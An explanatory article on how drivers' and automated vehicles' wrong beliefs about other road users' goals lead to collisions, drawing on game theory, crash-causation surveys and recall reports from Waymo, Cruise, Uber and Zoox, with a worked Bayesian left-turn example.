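# How not knowing other drivers' goals leads to collisions, and how automated vehicles are tested for it

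## What do drivers not know about each other?

Road users can judge where others are and how fast they are moving, but not where they mean to go, so a driver who merges or turns across traffic acts partly on a guess about the others' goals. Engineers who build automated vehicles have to express that guess in numbers, and much of the precise thinking about it comes from them and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls not knowing others' goals "a key source of driving hazards".

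On 14 February 2016 one such guess led to a collision with a bus in Mountain View, California. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was running a Lexus on El Camino Real. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car was preparing to turn right from a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. It had pulled over to the kerb so that others could pass on its left, a habit of human drivers that the engineers had begun to build into the software only weeks before. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the way. The car stopped, waited for some vehicles to go by, then began angling back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. KQED's *Slow and curious video shows how self driving Google car hit bus* described mostly cosmetic damage to the bus, while the Lexus needed a tow.

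The sensors had detected the bus. The software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it, and the test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Google said it could imagine that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, later told a conference audience that each side had made an assumption about the other and "the assumptions did not match", according to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*. The bus driver's assumption is conjecture by Google, which had some interest in an account where everybody made a reasonable mistake. Google did accept "some responsibility", because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved.

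An *agent* is any road user, human or automated, that chooses its own movements. The *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle whose driving is under study (here the Lexus), and its *planner* is the software that chooses its next movements. A *goal* is the place an agent is trying to reach within the scene, such as a lane, an exit or a point on the road, rather than its final destination. A *private parameter* is anything an agent knows about itself that others must guess, either its goal or a preference such as how close a pass it accepts. A *belief* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to another's possible private parameters, and a *prior* is the belief it holds before it has observed the other's behaviour. Software represents a belief as numbers, or sometimes as an assumption written into the code.

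In these terms, the collision looks a little different from Urmson's summary, because the two sides were probably wrong about different things. The bus was carrying on along the road, and its goal was hardly in doubt, but the software wrongly predicted that its driver would give way. The bus driver, if the company's conjecture is right, misjudged the car's goal. Google's accident report, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2016), states that the car had signalled a right turn as it approached the junction. A car standing at the kerb after such a signal looks as if it is waiting to turn right.

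Google then replayed the incident in simulation, with thousands of variations, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This updated the software's prior about large vehicles, but it would not have affected what the bus driver believed about the car.

### Where the guess enters the software

Waymo describes its current system in four steps. The car first finds its exact position on a detailed map that the company made in advance. The perception system then uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is nearby. Next, the software predicts the many paths each road user might take, which includes guessing their goals. Finally, it plans the car's own lane, speed and steering.

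*TNT* (2020), a prediction model from Waymo and Google Research, makes the guess unusually easy to see. For each nearby vehicle the model starts with about a thousand candidate points along the centre lines of the lanes. It gives each point a probability of being where the vehicle will be a few seconds later, keeps the likeliest fifty or so, draws one path to each, and then scores the paths. In symbols:

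$$p(\text{path}\mid x)=\sum_{\tau} p(\tau\mid x)\;p(\text{path}\mid \tau, x)$$

Here $x$ is everything observed so far (the vehicle's recent motion, the other traffic, the map) and $\tau$ is a candidate target. The first factor is the belief about the goal, and the second describes how the vehicle would drive there. If the first factor assigns the exit lane a probability of two per cent and the other driver takes the exit, making the second factor more precise will help little.

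Newer systems separate prediction from planning less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that still predicts other road users' behaviour but also generates the car's own trajectory. A separate onboard layer checks the result.

A belief changes as evidence comes in, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, set out the standard rule. Take the old probability of each possible parameter, multiply it by the chance that an agent with that parameter would have acted as this one just did, and rescale so that the total is one:

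$$p_k(\beta)=\frac{p(u_k\mid x_k;\beta)\;p_{k-1}(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}p(u_k\mid x_k;\beta')\;p_{k-1}(\beta')}$$

In this rule, $\beta$ stands for a candidate set of private parameters, $x_k$ for the positions and speeds at step $k$, $u_k$ for the actions the agents took at that step, and $p_0$ for the prior.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver waiting to pull out initially estimates an 80% chance that the bus will yield. A bus driver who is going to yield would still hold speed through any given second 30% of the time, and one who isn't would do so 90% of the time. If the bus holds its speed for one second, the estimate falls to 57%, and after another second it falls to 31%. A driver who pulls out within the first second is relying almost entirely on the initial estimate.

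Chen and colleagues also point out a problem with the rule. Because it only multiplies, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the other agent does. They fix this by mixing a little of the prior back in at every step. Some planners consider only one possible future. The one that Mondelli and colleagues tested assumes that every other vehicle will follow the centre of its current lane at constant speed, so its forecast changes only after the other car has already changed speed or lane.

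A method can also keep only its single best guess about a driver's goal, which falls between keeping the full set of probabilities and making a fixed assumption. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that has just entered a junction and not yet committed to a turn. A method that keeps only the most likely explanation of the car's motion so far may confidently conclude that it will go straight, while an experienced human driver would stay wary of a sudden left turn. The paper's method keeps the full distribution and also uses camera images, including of turn signals, because there is little motion to observe in the first moments.

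### Incomplete information and Harsanyi's types

On the road, agents have *incomplete information* when they do not know each other's private parameters, such as their goals, even if they see every position and speed. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, defined a game of incomplete information as one in which some or all players lack full information about the rules, including the other players' payoffs, options and knowledge. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, gives the slightly stricter modern definition, a lack of common knowledge of the rules or of the players' preferences. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. By that standard, two drivers who have each guessed the other's goal correctly still have incomplete information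 if neither can be sure that the other has guessed correctly.

Most of the time, drivers don't need to know each other's goals. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition under which road users interact only when their behaviour reflects the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights normally don't interact, because the lights determine who goes. Not knowing another driver's goal matters at merges, lane changes and uncontrolled junctions, where no signal determines who goes first.

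Harsanyi's difficulty was a regress. What one player does depends on a guess about what the other wants, on a guess about what the other guesses (a *second-order belief*), then on a third-order belief, and so on. On El Camino Real, whether the bus would yield depended on whether its driver expected the car to pull out, which depended on what the driver thought the car was trying to do. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory had made so little progress.

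Harsanyi's solution was to combine everything private about a player, both payoffs and beliefs, into a *type*. Before play starts, an imaginary lottery assigns each player a type. Everybody knows the odds, but each player sees only their own result. If $c_i$ is the type of player $i$, the odds are a joint distribution $R^*(c_1,\dots,c_n)$, and player $i$ judges the others by that distribution conditional on $c_i$. The joint distribution determines beliefs of every order, so nobody has to specify them one level at a time. Harsanyi also offered a second interpretation that suits traffic better, in which each player is drawn at random from a population of mixed types. The bus driver is then one draw from all the drivers who might have come along El Camino Real.

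Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties*, apply this to driving. Each vehicle's intention is its type. All vehicles share one probability distribution over intentions, and each vehicle's strategy is the best on average over the others' possible intentions. They justify the shared distribution by assuming that every vehicle can observe the same past trajectories and surroundings, and so can reach the same belief.

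Under this scheme, a correct belief can still give the truth a low probability. If four drivers in five yield in some situation, it is correct to believe there is an 80% chance that a driver will yield, but one in five will not. The term *belief error* covers that case too, because it means a belief that gives too little weight to the truth when a decision depends on it, whether or not anybody reasoned badly. In other cases the odds themselves are wrong, as Google concluded about buses. The shared distribution also looks doubtful in the bus case, because the Lexus's probabilities came from its engineers and their data, while the bus driver relied on years of personal habit, and the two had no reason to agree. Harsanyi knew that players' beliefs need not be consistent with each other and extended the theory to cases where they aren't, but driving models tend to keep the simpler assumption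 of a shared distribution.

### Hidden pedestrians and untidy driving

Game theorists distinguish incomplete information from *imperfect information*, and Harsanyi warned against confusing them. Imperfect information means not knowing some of the moves that players, or chance, have already made. On the road, it means not knowing the current state of the scene, such as the colour of a traffic light that faces the other way.

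A recent case shows the difference between not knowing a person's goal and not knowing the person is there. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, which opened an investigation. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) included Waymo's statement that the child had moved suddenly into the vehicle's path from behind a tall SUV. On that account, the child's goal hardly mattered, because the car lacked the information that a child was there, which a better-placed camera would have provided.

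In a real encounter, a driver can be unsure both whether another road user is there and how that person will behave. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a study of pedestrians behind obstacles, models these separately. One variable is 1 if a pedestrian exists and 0 if not, and others give position and motion. Another set of parameters describes behaviour, including how near the car must come before the pedestrian starts to move.

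Harsanyi's lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information by treating an unknown goal as the unseen result of a chance move, so the mathematical difference between the two is smaller than it looks. In practice, they differ in how the missing information can be obtained. No sensor can see a goal, so the agent has to announce it or others have to infer it from how the agent moves. Wang and colleagues list turn signals and hand gestures as ways to announce a goal, but note that these are not always available and that drivers often prefer to communicate through motion. Radio could help in principle, but the common vehicle-to-vehicle messages mainly make others aware that a vehicle is there, as *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) explains. Newer messages can carry planned manoeuvres, but they help only planners that use the information, and messages still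 get lost or arrive late.

Drivers' movements are also noisy, so two drivers with the same goal don't follow the same path to it. *MultiPath* (2019), an earlier prediction model, calls uncertainty about which lane an agent is trying to reach *intent uncertainty*, and uncertainty about the exact course it will follow to get there *control uncertainty*. TNT keeps the same division. Noise rarely changes which lane a car ends up in, but it makes goals harder to infer, because a small drift to the left may be the start of a lane change or may mean nothing. Chen and colleagues include a number for how consistently an agent picks its best action. The lower that number, the more alike all types of agent behave, and the less each observed movement can change the belief about an agent's type.

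### Destination and preference

Studies use two private parameters, destination and preference, which are easy to confuse because "intention" can mean either. Mondelli and colleagues treat the destination as hidden, and their method varies this goal position on the road to test a planner. Chen and colleagues treat a preference as hidden. In their study, two cars approach an uncontrolled junction, and neither knows whether the other is "aggressive", meaning less sensitive to a close pass. Another common preference parameter is social value orientation, a scale from egoistic to prosocial that *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a measure of individual drivers. *Driving is a Game* (2025) also lists work on uncertain intentions separately from work on defensive and aggressive styles.

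The division between destinations and preferences isn't perfectly clean. Jain and colleagues allow one parameter to hold either a target lane or a desired speed, and the intentions in Huang and colleagues' model include accelerating, which isn't a destination. The division still matters because much of the game-theoretic work on collisions varies preferences, while the testing work varies destinations. A result about drivers who misjudge each other's tolerance for a close pass doesn't necessarily apply to drivers who misjudge each other's exits. Destinations and preferences probably also differ in how long they stay hidden, since a driver's destination becomes clear once the car has turned, but a driver's tolerance may show only when somebody gets too close.

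Mondelli and colleagues claim that agents who head for their own goals without knowing each other's come to commit to incorrect beliefs and then behave dangerously. They cite no crash data for this, which is normal for a short methods paper but leaves the claim open. The Mountain View collision makes the mechanism easy to believe, even if only the bus driver's mistake concerned a goal, and that mistake is conjectured. By calling the problem "key", they also imply that it accounts for a large share of the danger on the road. But they note that their method does not cover drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking, and a drunk driver may be dangerous even when their goal is obvious. Crash records would be needed to show how much of the danger comes from people who misread each other and how much from people who were drunk or never looked.

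## How often do wrong assumptions about other road users lead to crashes?

The most detailed American evidence comes from 2005 to 2007, when NHTSA sent researchers to crash scenes across the United States to work out what had happened just before impact. They arrived while the police and at least one of the vehicles were still there. According to NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), this was the first nationally representative survey of its kind. The previous on-scene study, finished in 1979, had covered one small part of the country.

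The survey included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, emergency medical services had sent a crew, and at least one of the first three vehicles involved was a light passenger vehicle that needed a tow. It therefore misses late-night crashes and most minor ones. Researchers interviewed drivers, passengers and witnesses, examined the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 variables. The national sample contains 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted by their chance of selection to represent about 2.2 million.

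The researchers treated each crash as a simple chain of events. They identified the *critical event* that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car turning left across another's path, and then assigned the immediate reason for that event, the *critical reason*, to a driver, a vehicle or the surroundings. They normally recorded only one critical reason per crash. For a left turn into an oncoming car, it might be that the driver never looked, misjudged the other car's speed, or assumed that it would stop.

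In *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes*, Choi (2010) used the survey to compare crashes that began with a vehicle turning or crossing at a junction to all other crashes. The critical reason was attributed to a driver in 96% of the junction crashes and 92% of the others. The table shows the share of these driver-attributed crashes that had each of the main reasons.

| Critical reason | Turning or crossing at a junction | All other crashes |
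|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| False assumption of other's action | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Turned with obstructed view | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Illegal manoeuvre | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Internal distraction | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| Misjudgment of gap or other's speed | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Too fast for conditions, or aggressive driving | 1.0% | 22.8% |

"False assumption of other's action" is the code closest to a belief error. It is the second most common code at junctions, though far behind inadequate surveillance, and is nearly four times as common there as elsewhere. It accounts for 4.5% of driver-attributed crashes in the whole survey, and about seven in ten of those happened while a vehicle was turning or crossing at a junction. The code is less common away from junctions partly because about a third of the crashes there began with a vehicle running off the edge of the road, often with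 no other road user nearby to misjudge.

Two thirds of false-assumption crashes at junctions happened during left turns at traffic lights. Choi compared the number of crashes in each combination of manoeuvre and traffic control with the number expected if neither were related to the critical reason. Left turns at lights accounted for about 42,000 false-assumption crashes (after weighting), twice the expected number. Right turns at stop signs accounted for about 3,900, six times the expected number, but the sample contains only 74 right-turn crashes of any kind, so a few chance cases could easily explain that ratio.

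At junctions without lights or signs, left turns led to only about a third of the expected number of crashes caused by wrong assumptions. This is a little surprising, because nothing there shows who goes first. A likely explanation is that a traffic light gives drivers something to base an assumption on. A driver waiting to turn left on a green light has to give way to oncoming traffic and, when the light changes, guess whether the next car will stop. Without a light, drivers have less to assume, and those who crashed there were more likely to have misjudged a gap or turned with their view blocked.

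### What the 8.4% counts

The junction figure comes from 202 sampled crashes, which is enough to show that the code isn't rare but too few for fine comparisons. The bigger problem is that the code records the critical reason for a crash, which NHTSA warns is subjective, is often only the last failure in the chain, and should not be read as the cause. The evidence also comes partly from interviews, and a driver who has just hit somebody has a motive to say that the other driver did something unexpected.

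Some wrong beliefs are recorded under other codes. NHTSA defines inadequate surveillance as failing to look, or looking and not seeing, when a manoeuvre required it. A driver who pulls out without looking also wrongly believes the road is clear. Counting every junction crash in which the driver failed to look, had a blocked view, misjudged a gap or speed, or made a false assumption would bring the total to about 66%. But most of those crashes have little to do with hidden goals. A driver who never looked would have crashed even if the other car had displayed its destination.

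Because each crash is assigned only one reason, the 8.4% is below the true share of crashes in which somebody wrongly predicted what another road user would do. If a driver runs a red light and hits another driver who assumed they would stop, a researcher would probably assign "illegal manoeuvre" to the driver who ran the light and leave the other driver's false assumption out of the count.

The 8.4% may also overstate the role of hidden goals, because the code refers to the other driver's *action*, which may have nothing to do with a goal. For example, a driver may turn left in the mistaken belief that an oncoming car will stop at the amber light, even when the car is obviously going straight ahead. Choi's figures don't separate wrong guesses about goals from wrong guesses about yielding, so hidden goals account for an unknown part of the 8.4%, plus an unknown number of crashes filed under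 other headings.

### Newer figures from Great Britain

Great Britain has more recent data, though it has become less useful for this question. Police officers who attend a collision can choose up to six factors they think contributed to it. The original list of 77 included "failed to look properly" and "failed to judge other person's path or speed". The second is closer to misjudging a goal than anything in the American list, because it mentions the other person's path. According to the Department for Transport's *Road safety factors* (2024), officers chose it in 11% of the fatal collisions in 2022 for which they recorded any factor, and chose "failed to look properly" in 23%.

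The department has since replaced the list with a shorter one of 37 "road safety factors", which police forces began adopting in late 2023. It combined the two codes into "ineffective observation", which also covers pedestrians, to make the form quicker to fill in where separate codes added little to the analysis. That may be reasonable for most purposes, but the new code doesn't show whether a driver never looked or looked and guessed wrong.

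The Department for Transport's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties Great Britain* puts the merged code at 48% of collisions in 2024 in areas where officers still used the old list and the department converted their answers. The figure was 53% where officers used the new list directly. Neither number is comparable with the American 8.4% or 44.1%, because a British collision can have several factors and the American survey normally allowed one.

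For fatal collisions in 2021, the Department for Transport asked police forces to list the contributory factors again after a full investigation, at least eighteen months later. In the 1,053 collisions covered by the department's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023), officers dropped 36% of the factors first recorded, and 41% of the factors on the final list were new. The share of collisions with a misjudged path or speed fell from 12.7% to 11.2%, and the share in which a driver failed to look fell from 26.6% to 21.7%. The share with a driver exceeding the speed limit rose from 18.7% to 24.4%, and the share with a driver impaired by drugs rose from 5.8% to 10.1%.

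The department suggests that police may find it easier to assign errors of observation and judgement at the roadside, whereas a drug test takes time. If so, early police data slightly exaggerate misjudgement. But the share of fatal collisions coded as misjudgement fell only a little after full investigation, to about one in nine.

The form itself also affects the answers. In research the department published in 2026 as part of its guidance *STATS19 collection and use*, interviewers spoke to officers and analysts in five police areas. One participant said people miss factors "if you haven't got that far down the list", and another said busy officers use the quickest method. A change of a few points in any of these codes may therefore come from a new screen layout.

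### Cruise: a car in the wrong lane

Crash investigators have to reconstruct what a human driver expected, but an automated vehicle's software records its predictions, so investigators can look them up. Manufacturers also have to report safety defects to NHTSA, and some of those reports describe a wrong prediction in detail.

On 3 June 2022 a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the car stopped in the junction. The other vehicle then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the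 Cruise car at the rear right.

This is one of the clearest public examples of a wrong assumption about another road user's goal. The software inferred the goal from the lane, which Cruise argued "reasonably indicated" a right turn. The lane usually would indicate that, but the speed was evidence too. Drivers don't normally turn right at a city junction at 40 mph, so a vehicle still going that fast close to the junction was either about to brake very hard or not going to turn. Cruise's report gives no probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether the software had rated going straight as possible but unlikely, or had barely accounted for it.

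The police put most of the fault on the other driver, for speeding in the turning lane. Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making such left turns and shrank the area they served. On 6 July it released new software that, by Cruise's own analysis, would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. In August it filed a recall of the software in 80 vehicles. Its original *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says NHTSA had suggested the recall notice as the right way to tell the public.

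Cruise stressed that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 22,000 turns to one in several million. The figure also leaves out the times the software wrongly predicted an oncoming vehicle's goal without a collision. A count of those would matter more for judging how common such errors are.

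### Tempe: a person without a goal

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows a different way to misjudge a road user's goal. A test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published the vehicle's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

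Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then used the class to predict where the object was going. It generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and it could do the same for a bicycle in a lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian unless there was a crosswalk nearby. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that they would cross in the middle of a block, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

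It never classified the woman as one. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the class changed, so after each reclassification it treated her as a new object with no past movement.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
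| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its way |

The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds as she walked steadily across the road. Anyone watching would have seen that she meant to reach the other side, but Uber's list of possible goals for a vehicle or bicycle in that lane didn't include crossing the road. The software used fixed rules, but it had the problem Chen and colleagues warned about, because more evidence couldn't add a goal that the rules left out.

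The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. By then it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The NTSB named the test operator, rather than the bad prediction, as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would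 have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. A wrong prediction of where a person is going is much less dangerous when a separate system can brake for whatever is in the way.

### Zoox: a car that stopped

Software companies have improved since then, but a wrong prediction still led to a crash in Las Vegas in 2025. On 8 April an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, approached a car that was edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped to let it pass, and the two collided without injuring anyone (Carrier Management, 2025).

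Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would proceed into the robotaxi's lane. This was a belief error. Predicting that the car would probably pull out was defensible, since it was creeping forward, but the software gave too little weight to the chance that it would stop and planned a path that depended on the car not stopping. Zoox's simulations indicated that the fault arose only above 40 mph, where there is less time to recover from a wrong prediction. The company paused all its driverless cars, released new software on 16 and 17 April, and filed a recall of 270 vehicles on 1 May.

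The robotaxi wrongly predicted that the other driver wouldn't yield, though the driver's goal of getting out of the driveway and onto the road was probably clear throughout. Google's car made the opposite mistake in 2016, when it predicted that a bus would yield and the bus didn't.

### Is not knowing others' goals a "key source" of hazards?

These crashes also suggest that the American survey could miss many crashes involving wrong predictions. Its researchers would probably have assigned the critical reason for the Cruise collision to the speeding driver, and they might well have assigned it to the distracted operator in Tempe. Only the Zoox crash seems to fit "false assumption of other's action". The 8.4% therefore shouldn't be treated as an upper limit. These three crashes can't be used to calculate a correction, though, since we know about them because somebody documented a bad prediction.

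Even allowing for that, the records don't support Mondelli and colleagues' phrase as a description of human driving in general. False assumptions and misjudged gaps or speeds together account for under 8% of all driver-attributed crashes in the survey, compared with 13% for driving too fast for the conditions or for a curve and 21% for inadequate surveillance. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) lists speed-related factors, a broad group that includes aggressive driving, in 59% of fatal collisions in 2024. The uncounted belief errors would have to outnumber the counted ones several times over to match those shares. The claim is much more plausible for vehicles turning left at traffic lights, though much of the misjudgement there may be about whether somebody will stop.

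Mondelli and colleagues are writing about automated vehicles, which should have fewer crashes caused by drinking, inattention and speeding. Wrong predictions should therefore cause a larger share of the crashes that remain. These records contain little evidence of that share. The closest is Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in the eighteen months before Tempe. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle, 25 times from behind. Some of the following drivers may have wrongly expected the test vehicle not to brake, but others may have been looking at their phones.

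## How does a wrong belief about another car's destination become a collision?

Most wrong guesses about where another car is going do no harm, because the driver notices the mistake and brakes a little harder than planned. Crash records leave these cases out, and they usually list one reason for each crash, so it is hard to use them to work out the order in which things went wrong.

The steps are much the same for a human driver and a planner. An agent begins with a prior over the other car's possible goals. It uses the prior to predict where the other car will be over the next few seconds, then picks a plan that is safe if the prediction holds. As it carries out the plan, it eventually becomes committed, meaning that it can no longer stop short of the other car's path. Meanwhile, the other car's movement provides evidence about its goal. If the evidence contradicts the prior, the agent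 revises its belief and reacts with whatever room it has left.

A wrong belief about another car's destination is dangerous when it is corrected too late for stopping to help. If the same error is corrected half a second earlier, it may only make the ride less comfortable.

### A left turn, second by second

In this example, the numbers are invented and traffic drives on the right. The ego vehicle is starting a left turn across a junction at 5 m/s, and its front bumper is 12 m short of the oncoming lane. An oncoming car is 45 m from the point where the two paths cross, travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). Its driver will either slow by 2 m/s each second and turn off just before that point, or go straight on at a steady speed.

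If the oncoming car goes straight, it arrives after 3 seconds. The ego vehicle reaches the oncoming lane after 2.4 seconds and, if the lane is 3.5 m wide and the vehicle 4.5 m long, needs another 1.6 seconds to clear it, so the two would collide. If the oncoming car turns off, the lane is clear for the ego vehicle.

Suppose most drivers here turn off, so the planner gives "straight" a probability of 0.05. It predicts an empty lane and plans to keep going at 5 m/s, and it will brake only if "straight" becomes the likelier of the two. Stopping takes half a second of delay, in which the vehicle covers 2.5 m, and then another 2.1 m of braking at 6 m/s², about 4.6 m in all. The last useful moment to decide is therefore

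$$t_{\text{last}}=\frac{d}{v}-\delta-\frac{v}{2a}=\frac{12}{5}-0.5-\frac{5}{12}\approx 1.5\ \text{s}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the oncoming lane, $v$ the ego vehicle's speed, $\delta$ the delay and $a$ the braking rate.

The sensors read the oncoming car's speed once a second, with independent errors whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is 1 m/s. A car that is turning off should be doing 13 m/s after one second and 11 m/s after two, while a car going straight should still be doing 15. Both readings come out at 14.8. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of "straight" divided by the probability of "turning off". Each reading $r$ multiplies the odds by

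$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(r-v_{\text{turn}})^2-(r-v_{\text{straight}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{turn}}$ and $v_{\text{straight}}$ are the speeds expected under each goal. The first reading multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by about 1,340. The table shows the probability of "straight" for three different priors.

| Prior | After 1 s, 7 m from the lane | After 2 s, 2 m from the lane | Result |
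|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.997 | Brakes half a second too late |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.9996 | Stops 2.4 m short of the lane |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never brakes |

With a prior of 0.05, the planner ends up almost certain of the other car's true destination, but too late for that to help. Braking at two seconds would stop the ego vehicle about 2.6 m into the oncoming lane, and accelerating wouldn't get it across in time. Cruise's car similarly stopped in the path of the vehicle it had misread.

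The evidence is also weakest early on, when it would be most useful. After one second, the two goals predict speeds only 2 m/s apart, twice the typical sensor error. After two seconds, the gap is 4 m/s. The logarithm of the multiplier grows roughly with the square of the gap, so the second reading is much stronger evidence than the first, and any agent that has to commit early must rely mostly on its prior.

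Even odds is far too high a threshold for braking, though. If a collision is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the ego vehicle should brake whenever "straight" has a probability above about 1%, so it shouldn't have carried on at 5%. But under that rule it would also stop needlessly for the nineteen cars in twenty that turn off. Approaching more slowly is often a better compromise. At 4 m/s, the last useful moment to brake moves to about 2.2 seconds, and the second reading arrives just in time.

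*Contingency planning* makes this kind of compromise explicit. The planner prepares a different continuation for each thing the other driver may do, and chooses first movements that suit all of them. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) tests it in the driving simulator CARLA on a left turn much like this one, across the path of an oncoming car. The turn can be both quick and safe only if the oncoming car yields, which the planner can't determine beforehand.

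### Five kinds of belief error

The prior of zero in the table is a *missing possibility*, which no amount of evidence can revive. Chen and colleagues' remedy, mixing a little of the prior back in, deals with one version of the problem, in which a possibility starts with a reasonable probability and then drops to zero because of a noisy observation. After each update, Chen and colleagues replace the belief $p_k$ by

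$$(1-\epsilon)\,p_k+\epsilon\,p_0$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and $\epsilon$ a small number. Suppose the prior for "straight" is 0.05, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and a glitch at one second sets the probability to exactly zero. The mixture lifts it to 0.005, and the second reading then takes it to 0.87. Without the mixture it would still be zero.

This repair does nothing when the prior is zero, because a tenth of zero is zero. The designer then has to mix in another distribution, such as one that gives every goal on the map a small equal share. Even then, the ego vehicle may crash. If "straight" starts at a floor of 1%, it reaches only 5% after the first reading and passes 50% after the second, when the vehicle can no longer stop. No mixture raises the probability of a goal that is missing from the software's list, as crossing the road was for Uber's vehicle in Tempe.

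Mixing also has a drawback. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and the prior at 0.05, it pulls the probability of "straight" back to about 0.9 after every update, however long the evidence goes on. This is probably acceptable, because drivers change their minds. Someone who is slowing to turn off may find the side street blocked and carry on, and a planner that had assigned the turn a probability near 1 would then be slow to correct its estimate.

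A *wrong prior* is the most common cause of the result in the first row of the table. With a prior below about 0.17 for "straight", the probability of "straight" is still under 50% after the first reading. If the side street closed for roadworks last week, nearly everybody now goes straight, and a prior of 0.05 learned from last month's traffic is far too low. But if one driver in twenty does go straight, 0.05 is correct and better data won't help, so the planner has to leave more room.

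*Slow revision* can lead to a collision even when the prior is good. Suppose the prior is 0.3, which was enough to stop in time, but the engineers have told the software that the speed sensor's typical error is 2 m/s when it is really 1. The software then gives each reading too little weight, and the first one raises the probability of "straight" only to 0.39. Infrequent readings also slow revision. In the original example, with the prior at 0.05, one extra reading of 14.8 m/s at 1.4 seconds would have raised the probability to 0.88, with less than a tenth of a second to spare. Real sensors measure many times a second, so an actual automated vehicle would do better than the one in this example. But successive measurements often share the same error, and software that treats them all as independent will too quickly become overconfident in whichever goal that error makes seem more likely.

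A *wrong model of how goals show in behaviour* is worse, because the evidence then misleads the planner. The planner in the example assumes that drivers who go straight hold their speed, but a cautious driver going straight may ease off the accelerator when a car ahead starts to turn. If that driver's speed reads 13.5 m/s after one second, the planner takes this as a sign of turning off and lowers the probability of "straight" from 0.3 to 0.14. The driver's sensible caution has made a collision more likely. More frequent readings would make this error worse.

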